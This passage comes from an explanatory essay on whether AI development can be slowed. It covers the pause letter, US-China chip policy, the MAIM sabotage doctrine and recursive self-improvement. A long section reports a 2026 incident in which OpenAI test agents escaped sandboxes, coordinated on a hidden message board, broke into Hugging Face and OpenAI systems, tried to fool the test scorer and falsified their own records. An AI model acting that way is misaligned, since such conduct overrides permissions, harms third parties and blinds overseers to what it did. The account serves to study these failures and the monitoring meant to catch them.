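The institute had cited the Asilomar conference as a precedent, but Berg and his co-signers could have done the work they wanted stopped. Few of the people who signed in 2023 could have, so as a group they had little to give up. They also could not withhold grants or send inspectors. If the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, the letter did not change their incentives, and if they were in an assurance game, it gave them no way to check on one another. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed,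 told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust others to join.

The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence that AI's momentum is unstoppable. It would be stronger evidence if a government had imposed the moratorium and development had continued anyway, but no government tried. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, pointed to China, where companies needed official approval before offering chatbots to the public. That requirement shows that a state can delay a chatbot's release, but not that it can slow the training behind it.

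The episode does show that public concern and thousands of signatures were not enough to stop companies that preferred to continue. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026, AI executives were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. In 2023, the institute had asked governments to impose a pause if the companies would not.

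## The race with China as government policy

The most common reason American politicians give for not slowing AI development is that China would continue. Senator Cornyn gave this reason in reply to Amodei. It applies the competition view to states instead of companies, and it is easier to check because governments publish most of their policies. We can use those documents to find out who decided to treat AI as a race and whether they have acted as if they believed it was one.

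### Keeping chips from China

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for being a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security required companies to get a licence before selling China the best AI chips or the equipment to make them.

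The first rule covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but calculated nearly as fast, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train the model behind its R1 system of January 2025. By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already closed this gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of connection speed with a limit of 4,800 on "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400.

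Since then, policy has gone back and forth. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing requirements to much of the world to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the new requirements, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The administration had blocked sales of the H20 in April, and it allowed them again in July. That November, during a trade truce, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended for one year a rule restricting exports to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

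The largest concession came in January 2026, when the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. The United States takes 25% of the sales (Loveless, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, 2026). Buyers must also vet their own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

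On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies based in the United States are exempt. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. He told reporters that you don't want "to insult China just before you get there".

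American officials let China buy better chips in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which would be strange if they believed that a small lead in AI would decide who dominates the world. They argued that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which may be right. But they were willing to risk some of the lead for revenue and calmer trade relations, so it is hard to see why they could not do the same for safety.

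The controls also count against the momentum view. According to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, and Alibaba is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips. Enforcement is imperfect, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. Still, American officials seem able to affect how fast Chinese developers work, and they could regulate the chips of American developers more easily if they wanted to.

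### Winning as American policy

In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. According to the plan, this matters because whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

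The plan has more than 90 recommendations. Most would remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and power supplies, or sell American AI to allies while keeping it from adversaries. Officials are to consider a state's AI rules when they award money for AI projects, and may give less to states whose rules could hinder those projects. The plan also calls for research on controlling AI systems and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It does not include a way to use an American lead to gain time for that work, although gaining time is one of the best arguments for having a lead.

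In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with Executive Order 14363. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it and build agents that can test hypotheses. The department had 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one problem. Trump again described a race for "global technology dominance" and compared the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order is more modest than that comparison suggests. It covers research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and does not create a government project to build superintelligence. A year earlier, a congressional commission on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI.

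### What China's government says it wants

China's State Council, its cabinet, set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly promotes use of the technology, covering science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target for AGI. In TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, a Chinese ministry official says that more than 30% of large manufacturers now use AI and promises support for breakthroughs in chips and algorithms.

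China's leaders speak more about cooperation than Trump does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against letting AI become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, according to Asia Times (2026). Calls for cooperation also suit a country that is behind, because sharing would help it catch up and international rules might restrain the country ahead. But Beijing also regulates its own developers. Besides its approval rule for chatbots, A News reports that it has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking.

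The Chinese and American governments may not want the same thing. China's published plans suggest that its leaders care most about manufacturing, growth and independence from foreign suppliers, and its chip purchases fit this. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to develop its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". A government that put reaching superintelligence first would probably have bought as many H200s as it could. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress now so that it won't have to depend on Washington later.

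Some evidence also suggests that China wants more than factory software. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of developing superintelligence after that. The analyst Kitsch Liao says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A secret state programme is also possible, although it would need many chips, which China is short of.

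The two countries may be more alike than their slogans suggest. The American plan also sets no date for AGI, and in both countries companies talk the most about building it. There is good evidence that the two governments are competing for economic and military strength, but much less evidence that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence. A Chinese company could still build it without a government target, as American companies are trying to do.

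### How many months behind?

The size of the American lead affects how long American developers could slow down without losing it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combines many tests into one index, using a statistical model that estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is. This lets researchers compare models that were not all given the same tests. The lag is the time from an American model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that matches its score.

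Epoch made a similar estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 it found that they trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had put the gap at about a year. Many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight and Chinese lags increasingly cover the same companies. The estimates show a gap of months rather than years, but differences of a few months between them may come from the method.

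Scores can also mislead, because developers may tune a model to do well on familiar tests, which would make a follower look closer than it is in everyday use. Release dates don't account for models that companies keep for internal use. How much a lead in months matters also depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a seven-month lead means the leader's models can complete tasks twice as long. If it doubles every four months, the same lead means tasks about 3.4 times as long.

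If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-month American pause would use up most of a seven-month lead. But their progress may depend partly on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If such copying contributes much to Chinese progress, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too. Nobody knows by how much, and this uncertainty is a stronger argument against a long unilateral pause than against a short one.

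### Does talk of a race create one?

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because people who think they are in a race see caution and public debate as delays. Such talk can also start a real race, in which developers neglect safety and the risk of conflict rises. Even a clear victory could be dangerous, since it might give one group enormous power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared effort to solve common problems.

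The "missile gap" of the Cold War is a good example of a mistaken belief about a rival. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the Americans were ahead. Kennedy expanded the American missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union later built up its own.

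Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to superintelligence in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). He found little evidence that China's government was trying to reach superintelligence first, and thought Americans were describing a race it had not joined. Talk of a race helps companies that want less regulation and more public money. It could also start a race, because Chinese leaders who hear that the winner will dominate the world have good reason to try to win.

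It is difficult to show that talk had this effect. China released its 2017 plan two months after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the world's top player of the board game Go in a match in China. Americans then cited the plan as proof of Chinese ambition. Each country seems to have provoked the other, but the first provocation was a technical achievement rather than talk. The export controls probably did more than any slogan to convince Beijing that it needed its own chips. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agree that further controls will speed up self-sufficiency.

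The case for racing China has some substance. China and the United States could fight over Taiwan, and AI may help with cyberattacks, weapons design and intelligence. China's government censors its citizens and monitors them closely, and more capable AI would help it do both. In his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that a lead of only months might be enough. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment, which a close race would not allow. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme also shows that a rival's friendly statements are weak evidence of what it is doing.

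This gives Americans a reason to avoid falling far behind, but not necessarily to go as fast as possible. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. The value of a lead is also uncertain. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use that monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. AI might be different if a small lead grew by itself, so the value of a lead depends heavily on whether recursive self-improvement works.

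### A strategy that expects sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that the rivalry is real but argues against rushing. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. They recommend deterring rivals from seizing dominance, keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and competing in areas such as chip manufacturing.

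Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their main idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no major state would let a rival build an AI system that could overpower it. The threatened state would spy on the project first, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres, with missiles as a last resort. They argue that knowing this would deter any state from trying for sole control of superintelligence. They think this is roughly the situation already, and they want governments to make it more stable by stating what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

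If they are right, racing is much less attractive than it looks. In the earlier example of two developers and a prize, with a 10% risk of disaster, racing against a slow rival is no longer worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 37.5%, assuming a sabotaged racer ends up with nothing.

The weakest part of the theory is that a state has to know when to attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in "Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work" (2025) that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards AI dominance is gradual and hard to see. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem. A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also only delay a project that has backups and spare data centres, and the victim could retaliate. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the trigger to be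 an attempt to have AI improve itself without human involvement. Companies are likely to approach that point in small steps, so a rival would have no obvious moment to act.

A government that fears sabotage could also hide its work or defend it better instead of slowing down. The theory therefore depends on the inspections that Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend. Governments that could agree on inspections could probably also agree on limits without threatening each other's power stations.

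### The incident channel and the talks that followed

In September 2026, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first US-China AI talks under Trump, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposed alerts would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'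 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This sounds broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

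These agreements cover control of AI systems and their military use. Neither government has offered to limit the pace of development, and Bessent said explicitly that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said that both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This financial objection would apply even if China agreed to the same rules.

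The next round of talks, which the governments had set for 27 November according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, could get closer to the question of pace. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Shared requirements would take time to meet, which would slow both countries' releases a little without either having to trust the other to stop training.

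On 4 December, China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain". Washington and Moscow also kept competing after they set up their hotline in 1963, and took nine more years to agree on the first limits to their nuclear missiles. Trump and Xi have moved faster in some ways. Within a year, Washington loosened and then tightened its chip rules, and the two governments agreed to warn each other of accidents. The people who declared the race can evidently change its terms, but so far they have not tried to slow it.

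## The Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 can work only if developers notice when their AI systems do something dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that it was responsible. Most of the public evidence comes from two reports of 26 August. In one, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control.

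### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves the break-in worked. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI meant every agent to work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access or contact with other agents.

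ExploitGym estimates that nobody can break into 30–40% of its programs through the intended weakness, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

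### How the agents found one another

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a shared internal service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched.

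The agents soon divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others introduced rules for putting a job on hold or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But coordination was often poor. Agents overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan.

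Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. One hesitated to give up its very large remaining computing budget, but agreed after other agents urged it to go ahead.

### What they were looking for

METR inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended weakness. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

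On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Agents were looking for data stored at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Early accounts gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described agents searching Hugging Face for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report still says they were looking for solutions online. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The system classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and an agent could have both aims. The difference is important because stealing answers is cheating on one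 test, while learning to fool the scorer could make its results worthless on every task.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier and passed.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated over whether it had permission, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

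At least a fifth of the agents METR examined showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They were nearly always trying to deceive the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they aimed to deceive people. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators rely on the same records to find out what agents did.

### Who noticed, and when

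Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and locked the agents out on 13 July. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had already stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had driven an intrusion "end to end". OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, where unusual activity set off an alarm that led staff to investigate.

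The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI realised it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also been able to read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face said in its first statement that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

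OpenAI contained the agents by ordinary means. Staff stopped the test, cut off network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff believed they had shut down every copy of the experimental model and of closely related models, but on 29 July they found one more version running. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's agents had been behaving like this since May. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on web pages it couldn't open tried to get online through the shared software service. By 12 May agents were leaving notes there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and going online without permission.

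On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the following day.

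OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But the on-call team had identified the board eight days earlier, so the company failed to pass on what its staff knew. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report released the same day says only that they "could have".

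The company had also run the test without most of its usual safeguards. It switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. This was reasonable as long as the isolation held. But the agents also lacked the second model that reviews risky actions and the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products.

OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. It did use the system on many of its training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff worked with. Monitoring would not have changed the agents' scores, so the argument for switching off the filters doesn't apply to it.

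After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and it improved its monitoring after studying this attack, so the monitoring might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

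### Lost control or human decisions?

OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, but the incident also followed from decisions that people at the company made before and during the test. Several facts support both readings.

| Fact | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents chose a target outside their task | Loss of control |
| Agents meant to work alone organised a joint attack | Loss of control |
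| Most continued after recognising that they were out of bounds | Loss of control |
| OpenAI switched off filters and did not monitor reasoning | Human decision |
| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | Human decision |
| OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding a serious compromise | Human decision |
| Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for ways to cheat | Both |
| Agents used software flaws that nobody had known about | Both |
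| Training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour | Both |
| Agents remained active inside OpenAI for six days after Hugging Face shut them out | Both |

OpenAI's mistake is easier to understand because its staff had tested the sandbox and could not have fixed flaws they didn't know about. But they could have expected that some existed, especially after agents had found one in June. A second barrier might have contained the agents when the first failed.

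The agents' training is the hardest part of the case to classify as lost control or human choice. Agents often learned to probe their surroundings when their normal tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to it, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the experimental model. Nobody intended to teach this, so it is evidence that developers don't fully control what their models learn. But OpenAI designed the tasks and rewards, and it found much of the cheating only when it looked back after the attack.

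METR and Redwood could not check this part of the story because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well the company responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. So although there is independent evidence of what the agents did, most of what is known about the company's decisions comes from OpenAI.

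The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry would have to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, which could take months.

### The other incidents of 2026

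Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of those models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most 19 runs, or fewer than one in six, were affected. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described an incident involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack. METR says agents from other companies have also built improvised message boards.

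These cases make it less likely that the behaviour was a quirk of one experimental model. They also suggest that careless testing was common, which counts against the people who ran the tests. But an important difference may be what the agents knew. If staff tell an agent to attack a practice target and accidentally connect it to a real one, the agent may do what they asked without knowing the target is real. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote that their target was out of bounds and attacked it anyway.

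The institute's figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because testers choose difficult tasks and often remove safeguards, as OpenAI did. A low rate can still be serious when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at once, because one agent that finds a way out can tell the rest.

### How much does misconfiguration explain?

Security specialists have mostly treated the attack as a failure of ordinary precautions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends old remedies, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each credential can open, and describes the attacker's speed and autonomy as the only new elements. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and weak governance. Both are right that better precautions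 would probably have prevented the attack.

But a configuration error explains only why the agents had the opportunity. A spreadsheet program in the same sandbox would not have broken into Hugging Face. The agents did so partly because their tasks were impossible, their training had rewarded workarounds, and other agents influenced them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Fixing the sandbox would not have removed the agents' tendency to act this way, and the same model might have done something similar if it had found another opening.

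People at OpenAI could have prevented the harm, despite how the agents behaved. The on-call team could have stopped the test on 27 June, and leaders could have kept it stopped in July until they understood what had happened. Either decision would have delayed the testing, but OpenAI had no plans to sell the model that drove the attack. OpenAI does not say that a deadline or a rival made it resume so quickly. Competition is a poor excuse for ignoring an alarm, though it may help explain why the company was running so many agents with so little supervision.

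No other developer has published an equally detailed account, so the closest comparison is with OpenAI's own coding agents, most of which it already monitored. OpenAI evidently had the resources for such monitoring and thought it worthwhile for some of its work.

Negligence explains this attack's success better than the agents' autonomy does, since several simple precautions would probably have stopped it. But autonomy is the greater concern for future attacks. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the message board and the attack as they spent longer reasoning about a task, and developers are trying to build agents that can work for longer. Precautions that would have been enough in July may therefore not be enough for later agents.

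OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A similar rule on 27 June would have stopped the test, because staff had investigated that alarm and confirmed that it was real.

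## AI systems that help build AI systems

While some of OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, others were writing code for the company's staff. AI companies use such agents to help build their next models. If those models are better at this work, the generation after them may arrive sooner. This process, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do more of the building, is called recursive self-improvement. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and thought the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

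Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to take the momentum view literally. Most inventions improve only if people do the next piece of work, and those people can decline. If AI systems did all the work, and did it faster each time, a decision that took people months to reach might come too late to matter. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

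### When the loop would speed up

Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable does it twice as fast. Research also gets harder, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Let r be the number of times AI capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For capability to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).

If r is 1.3, that factor is about 1.70. Each doubling of capability takes 1.70 times as much work as the one before, but an AI that is twice as capable does the work, so it takes only 0.85 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. In general:

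time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of capability | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| First ten together | 27 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |

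Even when AI does all the research, progress speeds up only if r is above 1, and it slows down if r is below 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2. That range is too wide for us to know which column is closest to the truth.

If r stayed at 1.3, infinitely many doublings would occur in the model within about 41 months. This is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the process.

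One omission is the time and computing power that experiments need. Suppose an experiment takes a week to design and three weeks to run. If AI cut the design work to an hour, each experiment would still take just over three weeks, and research would go only about a third faster. A company could run more experiments at once by buying more chips, but chip factories take years to build. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on inevitability, are among the boldest defenders of the momentum view, but their case doesn't depend on this loop. They argued in 2025 that the need for computing power would limit what automated research could do by itself.

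The model also leaves out human review. If people spend one day in ten checking the work, and AI shortens the other nine days to one, checking takes up half the time. A company racing its competitors would then have much more to gain by cutting review. Managers can do that whenever they like, whereas they can't simply end a shortage of chips, but review is also one of the main ways to keep control of the systems. Review may also get harder. According to Business Today, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less effective check as models do more of their computation without writing it out.

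### What the companies count

The figures on how much AI contributes to AI research measure quite different things. Anthropic has published most of them, and the main outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to Anthropic's code that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September 2026 | Anthropic |
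| Code that a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day | 8 times the 2024 amount, in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "led" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| How much more productive Anthropic's staff felt with its best internal model | About 12 times, in October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls |
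| Growth in the test scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of speed. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review the code instead of typing it, and it calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the eightfold figure. Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. In one common type of model, eight times as much code multiplies total output by about 2.8 if coding is half the job, and by 2 if it is a third. The gain would be smaller if Claude writes longer or worse code than people did. Kwa adds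 that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

The figure for research that Claude "led" is more relevant to the question, because it covers work that Claude directs under human supervision. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so Claude helped assess its own contribution. Leading a quarter of the projects also doesn't mean causing a quarter of the progress, because a few important ideas may matter more than hundreds of routine experiments.

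OpenAI uses another definition. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also made this measurement itself. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance the field.

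The staff polls are the weakest evidence. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without help, and they may use the help for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, they typically said they worked three times as fast but their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks even those answers may be too high.

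### An outside estimate of Anthropic's speed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

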